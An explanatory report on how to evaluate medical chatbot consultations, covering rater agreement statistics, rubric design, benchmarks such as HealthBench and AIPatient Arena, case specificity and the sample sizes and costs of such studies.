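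At least two people should then score each conversation, or a good sample of them, without seeing each other's scores. Researchers should calculate agreement from these first scores, because raters will agree more after discussing a case. If two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third can decide. If three raters score from the start, the team can use the majority or the median, as in the 2025 AMIE study.

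Both the median and the majority vote can hide serious disagreement. In the study by Saggar and colleagues, three consultants graded the AI doctor's conversation with a teenage girl about self-harm. One gave it a clear pass, one a borderline grade and one a clear fail. The median grade is borderline, which shows neither this disagreement nor the AI doctor's failure to ask about drug use and sexual relationships, both essential in such a history. A majority vote can likewise hide a warning from the only rater who noticed a dangerous omission. Researchers should record these warnings and have another expert review the conversation, whatever the final score.

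Training also can't make all raters equally strict. Medical educators call severe examiners hawks and lenient ones doves. Suppose a hawk gives a doctor 2 and a chatbot 3, while a dove gives them 4 and 5. Both rate the chatbot one point higher. But if the hawk scored only the chatbot and the dove only the doctor, the doctor would appear to lead by a point.

The AMIE studies avoid this by having the same people rate every consultation on a case. Shah and colleagues also adjusted their statistical comparison for how generously each resident scored. Neither method helps if a lenient rater gives both sides the maximum score, or if a rater is strict only about one style, such as long replies.

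### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of conversations on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 histories are complete:

| | Rater B: complete | Rater B: incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: complete | 88 | 5 |
| Rater A: incomplete | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But both say "complete" 93% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

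kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both raters would say "complete" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49% of cases and "incomplete" in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49%. Chance agreement is therefore 86.98%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 complete and 45 incomplete histories, and still disagreed on ten, kappa would be 0.80.

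Whether the low figure matters depends on what the ratings are for. Rater A called seven histories incomplete, and Rater B agreed about only two of them, so these raters would be a poor choice for finding the consultations that went wrong. But both would report that 93% of the histories were complete, so their disagreement would hardly affect the chatbot's average.

This happens in real studies whenever nearly every answer is the same. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one question about the quality of conversations, yet kappa was −0.01. Some researchers therefore prefer measures that define chance differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that a rater who guesses would choose every answer equally often. Gwet's AC1 assumes that chance agreement is low when one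 answer dominates. For the 100 histories, the results are very different:

| Measure | Assumed chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 87% | 0.23 |
| Randolph's kappa | 50% | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 13% | 0.89 |

A study that reports only one of these figures can make the same raters look good or bad, depending on which one it reports. Publishing the four counts as well lets readers see where the disagreements are.

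For scores on a scale, a weighted kappa measures agreement between raters and counts small disagreements less than large ones. In the study by Saggar and colleagues, three consultants marked the AI doctor on each case's criteria. Their weighted kappas were 0.42, 0.22 and 0.35, which is weak agreement among experts who knew the exam.

The intraclass correlation is another option for scales. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between conversations. Suppose these differences account for 0.6 of the variation, differences in raters' strictness for 0.1 and other inconsistency for 0.3. The correlation for a single rater is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. Averaging the scores of three raters divides the remaining 0.4 by three, which raises the correlation to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.133) = 0.82.

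Real ratings can show much the same pattern. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), experts rated interviews on four OSCE-style scales. The correlation was 0.58 to 0.66 for a single expert and 0.80 to 0.85 for the average of three. A single rater's score, like the professor's in the study by Park and colleagues, is therefore much less reliable than an average of several.

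### Which questions raters agree on

Tu and colleagues report how well specialists agreed (Randolph's kappa) on each of the 32 questions they answered in the 2025 AMIE study. Kappa was above 0.6 on every question except how well the doctor or AMIE asked about medication (0.51). The next lowest values were for whether the advice on escalating care was appropriate (0.64), how well the doctor or AMIE asked about past illnesses (0.66) and whether the management plan was appropriate (0.69). Agreement was highest on whether explanations were comprehensive (0.91) and on looking after the patient's welfare (0.90), and was 0.89 on empathy.

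Specialists agreed more about empathy than about medication, but here they count as agreeing if they both rated AMIE at least as good as the doctor, even if their scores differed. Ties counted in AMIE's favor, so two specialists would agree by this measure if one gave AMIE a 5 and the doctor a 2 while the other gave both a 3.

With two possible answers, Randolph's kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. The 0.51 for medication therefore means that pairs of specialists agreed about 76% of the time, and the 0.91 for comprehensive explanations means they agreed about 96% of the time. Specialists can easily agree when AMIE does at least as well in nearly every case. When the two are closer, specialists with similar standards may still give different answers. This could explain the result for escalation, one of the two questions on which AMIE had no significant lead.

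Shah and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. They compared how each resident's scores ranked AI co-clinician, GPT-Realtime and the doctors in the ten cases that two residents played. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Tau-b was 0.92 for the total score on the case rubric and 0.88 for history-taking. On the general rubric, it was 0.44 for empathy, 0.14 for clear explanations and −0.06 for addressing the patient's concerns. Each resident rated their own consultations, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the conversations.

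Physicians had similar trouble in *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests chatbots that explain to patients how to care for themselves after leaving the hospital. The physicians agreed closely on overall quality (0.87 on a version of Gwet's measure for scales), but the correlation between their rankings of the conversations was only 0.21. Raters like these could confirm that a chatbot is generally good but not reliably pick out its weaker conversations. Agreement on the order was especially poor for clarity and clinical relevance, and the team concluded that the rubric needed to define both more precisely.

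## Writing the rubric: broad ratings or detailed criteria

The physicians who disagreed about clarity in *DischargeBench* may have understood the word differently. Rubric writers can leave such words for raters to interpret or spell out what to look for. A broad rubric is quick to use and suits almost any patient. A detailed one takes longer to write and may fit only one case, but a developer can learn more from it.

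### From broad to detailed

The broadest rubrics consist of one yes-or-no question about the whole conversation. The General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire (GMCPQ), which British doctors use to collect feedback, includes the statement "I am confident about this doctor's ability to provide care." A patient who answers "no" may have doubted the doctor's knowledge or disliked the doctor's manner.

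With five-point ratings, raters score different aspects of the conversation separately. On the GMCPQ, patients rate listening, politeness and other qualities from "poor" to "very good". Tu and colleagues used this questionnaire unchanged in the 2025 AMIE study and adapted two other sources, including PACES, a clinical examination for doctors run by the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. A typical PACES item rates how well the doctor asked about medication, from 1 (unsystematic and unpracticed) to 5 (thorough, systematic, fluent and professional). The AMIE form described only the two ends of the scale, so raters had to decide for themselves what a 3 meant.

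The other source was the PCCBP (patient-centered communication best practice) guideline, which describes six functions of a medical interview. Specialists gave one rating for each function, guided by a list of published behaviors. For building a relationship, the actors instead answered a separate question about each behavior, such as whether the doctor showed interest in them as a person. Unlike a specialist's single rating, their answers can show which behavior was missing.

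The Master Interview Rating Scale, which medical schools use to assess communication, has 28 items, including pacing, avoiding jargon and agreeing on a plan. Each is scored from 1 to 5, but the original scale describes only scores of 1, 3 and 5. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) added descriptions for 2 and 4 so that every score matched a specific behavior. Raters can score every item from a transcript except pacing and nonverbal encouragement, which require a recording.

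Describing every answer is especially useful when a decision can be wrong in opposite ways. The AMIE specialists judged whether the doctor or chatbot had correctly decided if the patient needed an in-person or video visit. Two of the four possible answers described correct decisions, one described missing a necessary visit, and one described recommending an unnecessary visit. On a five-point scale of "appropriateness", both mistakes could get a 2, although missing a necessary visit might harm the patient and an unnecessary one mostly wastes time.

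The most detailed rubrics contain criteria written for a single case. In a published HealthBench example, a user has found an elderly neighbor unresponsive on the floor, and one criterion rewards telling the user to call emergency services immediately.

| Type of rubric | Real item | What a bad result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on the whole conversation | Patient is confident in the doctor's ability (GMCPQ) | What went wrong |
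| Five-point rating | How well the doctor asked about medication (PACES) | Which question was missing |
| Many items, some points described | Avoiding jargon (Master Interview Rating Scale) | Which words were the problem |
| Every answer described | Whether the doctor recommended a needed or unneeded visit (AMIE study) | Why the doctor misjudged it |
| Criteria for one case | Telling the user to call emergency services (HealthBench) | Whether the chatbot would miss other emergencies |

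### Scoring one consultation both ways

Suppose Ruth opens with her question about painkillers for her headache. The chatbot says the headache must be wearing her down, then asks where the pain is and what medicines she takes. Ruth answers that the pain is in her right temple and she takes ramipril for high blood pressure. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food, explains in plain language how it works, and advises her to see a doctor if the headache lasts another two weeks.

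On a broad rubric, a rater might give the chatbot 3 out of 5 for history-taking, 5 for communication and 2 for its advice. The developer learns that the chatbot is pleasant and its advice is poor, but not what to change. A rubric written for Ruth's case gives more to work with:

| Criterion | Points if met | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about pain when chewing | 3 | No | 0 |
| Asks about changes in eyesight | 3 | No | 0 |
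| Asks which medicines she takes | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Tells her to see a doctor the same day | 5 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Shows sympathy | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends ibuprofen despite the ramipril | −3 | Yes | −3 |

The chatbot earns 1 of 15 possible points, or 7%. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with ramipril, damage the kidneys. The chatbot asked about Ruth's medicines but did not use her answer, so telling it to ask about medicines more often would not help. It also failed to ask about two warning signs. To find out why, the developer could repeat the case with the jaw pain in Ruth's opening message. If the chatbot then tells her to see a doctor the same day, it can recognize the disease, but its questions need to improve.

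Detailed criteria can count one mistake twice. If the chatbot had asked about chewing, it might also have recommended a same-day visit, so one missing question may account for 8 of the 14 lost points. The list also covers only what its author thought of. If the chatbot had told Ruth to stop taking ramipril, none of the seven criteria would have covered this, but a doctor giving an overall safety rating would probably have noticed, so it makes sense to add at least one broad question about safety to a detailed list.

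### The same average can need opposite repairs

Two invented chatbots both average 70 out of 100:

| Dimension | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 90 | 45 |
| Explanation | 80 | 70 |
| Medication safety | 40 | 95 |
| Average | 70 | 70 |

Chatbot A asks good questions but recommends dangerous drugs or doses. Its developer could add an automatic check for doses and interactions, or stop it from recommending drugs at all. Chatbot B gives safe advice about drugs but needs to ask patients more questions.

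Real models show similar differences. In *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), twelve models consulted with AI patients based on the hospital records of 437 people. An AI judge scored each consultation on eight dimensions, starting with 5 points on each and deducting points for listed faults. Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both averaged 3.51, but the newer model was better at diagnosis (3.04 versus 2.63) and worse at following up unclear answers (2.61 versus 3.22). The average alone would not show these changes.

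Even the tie depends on the weight of each dimension. Niu and colleagues gave diagnosis 25% of the total, medication 20%, professional conduct 5% and each of the other five dimensions 10%. With equal weights, the older model would lead 3.78 to 3.67. A team should choose its weights before seeing the results, as Niu and colleagues did, and publish the separate scores so that others can apply their own weights.

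An average can also stay nearly the same while the scores for individual criteria change. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.76 with the original patients and 3.75 with patients based on 67 psychological inpatient records from a Chinese hospital, most of them for adolescents. But with the second set of patients, its score for covering the necessary information fell from 2.48 to 1.44, while its scores for medication and for handling unclear answers rose.

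Separate scores also let the team examine whether poor diagnoses came from poor questioning. It selected 190 consultations in which every model had obtained enough information for a correct diagnosis. Diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in these consultations than across all cases, but medication scores barely changed. Better questions might therefore improve diagnosis a little, while medication advice would need separate work. The 190 cases may also have been easier to diagnose, in which case better questions would help even less.

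### Checklists and global ratings

Medical educators have long debated a similar choice. An OSCE examiner can tick off what the trainee did on a checklist or give a global rating of the whole performance. In 1999 Hodges and colleagues showed that checklists can penalize expertise, even though they seem more objective. When medical students, residents and experienced family doctors took the same OSCE, the experienced doctors received better global ratings than the other two groups but worse checklist scores.

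Experts often need fewer questions because they recognize a likely disease early and ask about what would confirm or rule it out. A rheumatologist might ask Ruth about chewing and eyesight within a minute and send her for treatment. A student who asked every standard question could score more points and still not realize how urgent her case was.

One reply is that the problem lies in the choice of items. In 2014 Yudkowsky and colleagues compared checklists that reward thoroughness with ones limited to items that help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. Weights can also favor those items, as with the points for Ruth's jaw pain and eyesight. Thoroughness is also sometimes necessary. An expert who skips the question about allergies will usually cause no harm, but a chatbot that skips it with a million patients will harm some of them.

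Global ratings require examiners with enough experience to judge the whole performance, and a good impression in one area can raise the scores in others. In 2015 Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that had used both global ratings and checklists in simulations. Raters agreed with each other about equally well using either method, but global ratings were more consistent across stations. Many of these studies tested procedures such as surgery, so the results may not fully apply to consultations.

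Checklists and global ratings could both overrate chatbots. A chatbot can ask forty questions without getting tired, which earns points on a checklist, and its fluent writing may improve a global rating. The physician referee who compared AMIE's many questions to a medical student's was describing the kind of candidate a checklist favors. Limiting the number of turns makes a chatbot choose its questions, and Niu and colleagues allowed only 15 turns. Deducting points for irrelevant questions would have a similar effect. When evaluating a chatbot, it is safer to combine a short list of decisive criteria with a separate global rating from a doctor than to use either alone.

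### HealthBench

HealthBench is the best-known test that scores chatbots on detailed medical criteria. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to +10. A grader, normally the language model GPT-4.1, decides whether the chatbot's reply meets each one. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as in Ruth's 1 out of 15.

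HealthBench uses fixed transcripts, so the chatbot only has to answer the user's last message, as OpenAI explains in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). A reply can earn points for asking Ruth about her medicines, but the test cannot show whether the chatbot would then recommend ibuprofen anyway. HealthBench's criteria would be just as useful for scoring live consultations.

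Physicians can disagree even about whether a reply meets a single criterion. OpenAI found that agreement between them ranged from 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same reply on the same criterion did not all agree. Since 77% of the judgments were "met", much of the agreement could be chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at slightly under 0.4. Nearly all cases had only two judges, so a majority vote could not settle most disagreements.

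Physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from inconsistency the data could not explain. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Physicians disagreed much more often when the conversation lacked important information or was ambiguous (28.0%) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). When the uncertainty was purely medical, with no clear answer even for experts, the rate was only 13.4%.

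This suggests that researchers can reduce disagreement by giving raters more facts about the patient. The improvement might be small, because these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The analysis also covers just 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses in many conversations. Physicians' agreement may be higher or lower on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

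*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. This would make it easier to trace why a drug or test earns points. But guidelines usually include less on how to reassure a frightened patient or notice that someone is holding back, so a consultation rubric would still need criteria from clinicians and patients.

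*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark from March 2026, has exactly 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. Its main score gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of them. This prevents a model from earning a respectable average with poor replies, but a developer whose model improves from meeting two criteria to meeting nine would see no change in the score.

OpenAI's own successor, HealthBench Professional, tests how well a model helps clinicians with consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored higher than human doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. Helping a clinician differs from consulting with a patient because a clinician can usually supply the relevant findings and question a bad answer, while Ruth doesn't know that her jaw matters.

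### Scores that hide differences

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near the maximum, making it hard to distinguish good performance from better. OpenAI published results for seven of its models on the full HealthBench and two subsets: Consensus, which uses criteria that at least two physicians validated, and Hard, which consists of difficult conversations.

| Model | Full HealthBench | Consensus | Hard |
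|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1% | 96.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2% | 95.7% | 46.2% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 thinking are 35 points apart on the full test but only 7 apart on Consensus, where the smaller GPT-5 model scores slightly higher than the larger one. The newest of these models date from 2025, so current ones have even less room to improve on Consensus. Such a subset can still help check whether an update has broken something important, but it is a poor way to rank the best models.

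Ceiling effects can also come from what a dimension leaves out. In *AIPatient Arena*, GPT-5.5 scored 4.99 out of 5 for "medical interview questioning skills" but failed to ask about past medical history in 93% of consultations. The questioning dimension deducts points for repetitive, unclear, leading or confrontational questions and for abrupt changes of topic, while missing essential questions count under a different dimension. A hospital that read only the dimension's name could easily choose the wrong model for taking histories.

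Limits on deductions have a similar effect at the lower end. In an example that Niu and colleagues published, the chatbot ignored a 71-year-old man's fear or discomfort three times. The rubric deducts one point each time, up to a maximum of two for lack of empathy. The chatbot therefore got 3 out of 5 for professional conduct, and ignoring him again would not have lowered the score. The developer can show differences that the limit hides by also reporting the number of faults.

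The expert review of *AIPatient Arena* also produced high scores. Twenty medical experts reviewed 120 consultations, 30 from each of four models. According to the methods section, they rated how well the AI judge's assessment matched their own opinion, so an expert could give a 5 out of 5 to an accurate assessment of a terrible consultation. The median rating was between 4.20 and 4.95 for each of the 32 combinations of model and dimension. Niu and colleagues call these ratings "satisfaction scores", and parts of the article read as if the experts had rated the consultations.

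These ratings support the AI judge less than they appear to, because the experts saw its assessment before giving their opinion. People often accept a plausible judgment that they would not have reached themselves. Each group of five experts also reviewed only one model's consultations. MedGemma's consultations received the highest ratings, but its group may have been more lenient. A stronger test would compare the AI judge's scores with scores from experts who used the same rubric but had not seen the judge's.

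Vague wording hides differences by combining separate qualities in one rating. The top description for PACES history-taking requires the doctor to be thorough, systematic, fluent and professional. A chatbot may always be fluent but only occasionally thorough. If one rater gives it a 4 for fluency and another a 2 for questions it failed to ask, the average of 3 describes neither its fluency nor its thoroughness. Rating thoroughness separately solves this problem, but more precise wording won't remove all disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria that called for a value judgment, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation.

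Researchers also need a rule for items that do not apply. In the study by Geathers and colleagues, ten interviews with 28 items each could have produced 280 scores, but experts gave only 174 because some items did not suit some interviews. Suppose those 174 scores averaged 3. Entering a 5 for each missing score would raise the average to 3.8, and entering a 1 would lower it to 2.2, even though the students' performance had not changed.

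A rubric that starts with full marks and deducts points for faults gives full marks by default for skills the consultation never tested. If a patient never gives an unclear answer, the chatbot gets 5 out of 5 for handling unclear answers. On the AMIE form, a single option covered "cannot rate", "does not apply" and "doctor did not perform this" for several history-taking questions. If researchers leave these answers out of the average, a doctor who forgets to ask about family history loses no points. "Not applicable" and "not done" should be separate options, and the case author can decide in advance which items apply.

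Before the main study, a team can check for these faults by scoring a few deliberately bad consultations. In one, the chatbot could be charming but miss an emergency. In another, it could ask every standard question but ignore the answers. If either gets a good score, the rubric needs changing. The team can also consider removing criteria that every chatbot meets in the trial, except those about serious harm, where even one later failure would matter.

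## Deciding how many cases and ratings are needed, and what they cost

A team with a working rubric still has to decide how many conversations to score. To get more scores, it can add cases, add raters or run the same case several times. Each option reduces a different kind of error and costs a different amount.

### Case specificity

A chatbot that sends Ruth to a doctor the same day may still miss a heart attack in another patient. Medical educators use the term case specificity to mean that performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on another. Researchers found this in the 1970s while looking for a general skill of clinical reasoning. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes how teams at Michigan State and McMaster universities watched experienced doctors and students with patient actors and had them explain their thinking. Both groups worked in much the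 same way, forming several possible diagnoses within minutes and then asking questions to test them. The experts' early ideas were better, but the correlation between performance on one problem and the next was typically only 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Knowledge of the particular disease seemed to matter more than any general skill.

Scores in a specialist intensive care exam depended heavily on which patients the trainees examined. Trainees in Australia and New Zealand each examine two real patients, and a different pair of examiners scores each performance. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024) analyzed 592 of these performances in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*. The correlation between trainees' scores on their two patients was only 0.30. Differences in ability accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, the cases for 63.4% and examiners'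 strictness for 3.5%.

The 63.4% includes differences in patient difficulty as well as case specificity, because trainees saw different patients. The 3.5% may also understate how inconsistent the examiners were, because each pair discussed the trainee and could change their scores before recording them.

Educators measure the combined effect of these errors as reliability, the share of the variation in final scores that comes from real differences between candidates. For high-stakes exams, they usually want at least 0.8. Hoffman and colleagues estimated what other versions of their exam would achieve:

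| Patients per trainee | One examiner per patient | Two examiners per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Reliability is 0.27 when two examiners score a trainee with the same patient and 0.40 when each scores the trainee with a different patient, though both designs produce two scores.

### What OSCEs show about the number of cases

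An OSCE has more patients than this exam, but often still too few for reliable scores. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (2011), by Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, combined 39 studies and found an average reliability across stations of 0.66. According to *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, the review's average was about 0.56 for exams with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for those with more.

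Testing time has a similar effect. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, report OSCE reliabilities of 0.54 for one hour of testing, 0.69 for two, 0.82 for four and 0.90 for eight. An oral exam based on patient cases had almost the same figures, though it was much less standardized. Each set of figures comes from a single study, so small differences mean little. From this and other research, they conclude that OSCEs owe their reliability mainly to the number of cases and examiners each student meets, and much less to standardization. A team evaluating a chatbot might therefore learn more by writing forty more cases than by spending months perfecting the scripts for ten.

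Later research complicates this advice. *Impact of station number and duration time per station* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 reliability estimates and found the highest average, 0.88, in OSCEs with five to ten stations of less than ten minutes each. But the pooled exams came from different places, and the short ones may have had better rubrics or students whose abilities varied more, so the result does not show that removing stations from an exam would make it more reliable.

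Some researchers doubt that differences between cases are the main source of error in scores. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) found that about 80% of the error in one set of exam scores came from differences between items within the same case. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study from 2022, attributed at most about 2% of the variation to cases and recommended more items per case. In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether the apparent variation in a student's performance from case to case might be an artifact of imprecise measurement. If each case gives only a rough score, students' scores on two cases will correlate weakly even if each student is equally good at both.

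These objections are a reason to judge each case by more than one question, but not a good reason to use fewer cases. In the 2006 analysis, reliability was highest with two or three items per case (0.58) and only slightly lower with one (0.54). A hundred cases with a few decisive criteria each would fit this evidence better than five cases with a hundred criteria.

Brannick and colleagues found that OSCEs measured interpersonal skills less reliably across stations than clinical skills. In *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians*, doctors' scores on all 13 communication items varied substantially from case to case. If chatbots are similar, one that comforts a patient well may still handle an angry father badly, and a team needs many cases to score communication as well as medical knowledge.

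### Whether to add cases or raters

All of this evidence comes from people. A team can use generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to work out what its own study of chatbots needs. Unlike the intraclass correlation, this method separates the error that comes from cases from the error that comes from raters. If every model meets the same cases and the same raters score every conversation, the formula is:

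reliability = Vm / (Vm + Vmc/nc + Vmr/nr + Vres/(nc × nr))

Each V is a variance, which measures how widely scores are spread:

- Vm is the real difference between models in overall ability.
- Vmc is how much models differ in which cases they do well on, which is case specificity.
- Vmr is how much raters differ in which models they favor.
- Vres is everything else, including chance.

The number of cases is nc and the number of raters is nr. Cases that are hard for every model and raters who are equally strict with every model do not add to the error.

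Suppose a pilot study gives variances of 0.04, 0.20, 0.01 and 0.15, in that order. With 10 cases and 3 raters, the three error terms are 0.20/10 = 0.020, 0.01/3 = 0.003 and 0.15/30 = 0.005. Reliability is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.028), or about 0.59. Other designs give these results:

| Cases | Raters per conversation | Scores per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.66 |
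| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.87 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.78 |

Using ten times as many raters barely improves reliability, because the error from having only ten cases stays at 0.020. Even with unlimited raters, reliability could not exceed 0.67. Using ten times as many cases instead raises reliability to 0.87 and requires the same number of scores as adding the raters.

The last design does worse because a single rater scores everything, so any preference that rater has for one model's style never averages out. The team could instead divide the 300 cases among ten raters, with each rater scoring all the models on 30 cases. Each conversation would still get only one score, but reliability would be about 0.95. However, this would take 300 consultations with each model, compared with ten for a ten-case design.

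Raters can matter more when the variances differ. In *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, raters scored physicians' heart ultrasound examinations. With global ratings, 10.1% of the variation came from raters favoring different physicians and 7.1% from physicians doing better on different cases. With a checklist, both figures were about 2%. A team that relies on global ratings may therefore need more raters than one that uses detailed criteria.

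Reliability can be low because the models perform similarly, rather than because the study was too small. If Vm in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.04, 100 cases and three raters would give a reliability of only 0.63, because the models would be too similar to rank with confidence. A hospital might not mind, since it could choose the cheapest model. A pilot with only two or three models gives a very rough estimate of Vm, so it makes sense to try several plausible values in the formula.

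### How precise a score is

A developer often wants to measure how good one chatbot is rather than rank it against others. If a chatbot gives safe advice in 80% of cases, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of different cases. The margin is about 25 percentage points with 10 cases, 8 with 100 and 2 with 2,000, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

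The formula is too crude for 10 cases, because adding its margin of 25 points to 80% gives more than 100%. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, gives a range of 49% to 94%. A chatbot that gave safe advice in eight of ten cases could therefore give unsafe advice in anywhere from 6% to about half of similar cases.

Each score a study reports has its own margin. If 2,000 cases cover 20 kinds of complaint equally, each complaint has 100 cases, and a score of 80% for one complaint again has a margin of about 8 points. For MedPI's largest groups, which have twelve patients each, the margin would be about 23 points.

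Giving both sides the same cases, as in the AMIE studies, also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose two chatbots both give safe advice in 72 of 100 cases, only the first does in 12, only the second does in 4, and neither does in the other 12. The first scores 84% and the second 76%. If they had seen different patients, the margin of error on this 8-point difference would be about 11 points, so the second might be better. With the same patients, only the 16 cases on which they differ affect the comparison, and the margin falls to just under 8 points, so the evidence narrowly favors the first chatbot.

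These margins account only for chance differences in which cases the team drew. They do not account for errors introduced by an actor who reveals too much or a case set that leaves out children.

### Why a repeat is not a new case

A team can cheaply get more conversations by running each case several times. Fajardo and colleagues had each model consult each patient up to three times, so their 7,097 conversations cover only 366 different people.

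Repeats of one case tend to have similar results. If a chatbot does not know that jaw pain can be a warning sign, it will probably fail Ruth every time. The design effect measures how much information this similarity costs:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of runs per case, and ρ measures how similar the results of runs on the same case are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the results of runs on different cases, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of different cases that would be equally informative.

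Suppose a team runs 20 cases ten times each and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 200 conversations provide about as much information as 31 different cases run once each. For a score of 80%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, but treating all 200 conversations as independent would give 5.5. Running each case a thousand times would not help much, because 20 cases with this ρ can never provide more information than about 33 different cases run once each.

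Small changes to a case have the same problem. Ten versions of Ruth with different names and jobs are a good test of whether the chatbot treats people differently, but they are still mostly one case. Adding criteria doesn't add patients either, so 30 judgments about one conversation are not 30 independent tests of the chatbot.

Repeated runs of the same case are still useful for measuring consistency. A chatbot that sends Ruth to a doctor in seven runs out of ten can recognize the danger but does not do so reliably, and a single run would not show this. Two or three runs per case are often enough to estimate how much a chatbot varies, and the rest of the budget can go to new cases.

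### When no harm occurs

Some mistakes are so serious that a developer hopes to see none. Even if 100 consultations contain no dangerous advice, the true rate could easily be above zero. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no dangerous advice in 100 independent consultations would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 30,000 people among a million patients.

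When no harm occurs in a set of consultations, three divided by the number of consultations approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm. A team therefore needs about 3,000 consultations without any harm to show that harm occurs less than once in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it occurs less than once in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the raters notice every dangerous reply. If they catch only half, 100 consultations without a reported problem are compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

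Few teams can run 30,000 consultations with actors, but any team can concentrate on patients for whom a mistake would be dangerous. Suppose one user in 200 has a warning sign like Ruth's. A random sample would need 20,000 consultations to include 100 such patients, but a team can write 100 such cases itself. If the chatbot misses the danger in 10 of them, the estimated rate of missed dangers among all users is 10% of 1 in 200, or 1 in 2,000. This estimate covers only the dangers the team thought of, and it depends on knowing how common they are. A team should report these results separately, because readers could mistake a 10% failure rate on deliberately dangerous cases for the rate among ordinary patients.

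### What the work costs

Most of the cost is people's time. Johri, Jeong and colleagues, in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, estimated that for 10,000 conversations, people would need about 500 hours to play the patients and 650 hours to score the results. In their framework, CRAFT-MD, language models do most of this work, and the same number of conversations took 48 to 72 hours of computing and 15 to 16 hours of expert review.

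Their estimate for people is low for a full consultation, because it allows only about three minutes of acting per conversation. The text consultations in the 2025 AMIE study lasted up to 20 minutes. At that length, 10,000 conversations would take the actors up to 3,333 hours, and the team would also have to recruit and train them.

Detailed rubrics take even more rater time. If people scored all 7,097 MedPI conversations on all 105 dimensions, they would make 745,185 judgments. At 20 seconds each, this would take about 4,140 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one doctor. Some dimensions apply only to certain kinds of visit, so the actual number of judgments would be lower. But the 20 seconds do not include reading the conversation, and a second rater would double the total.

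| Work | Assumed time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in 10,000 short conversations (Johri and colleagues) | 3 minutes each | 500 |
| Acting in 10,000 full consultations | 20 minutes each | 3,333 |
| Scoring 10,000 conversations (Johri and colleagues) | About 4 minutes each | 650 |
| Scoring 7,097 conversations on 105 dimensions | 20 seconds per judgment | 4,140 |
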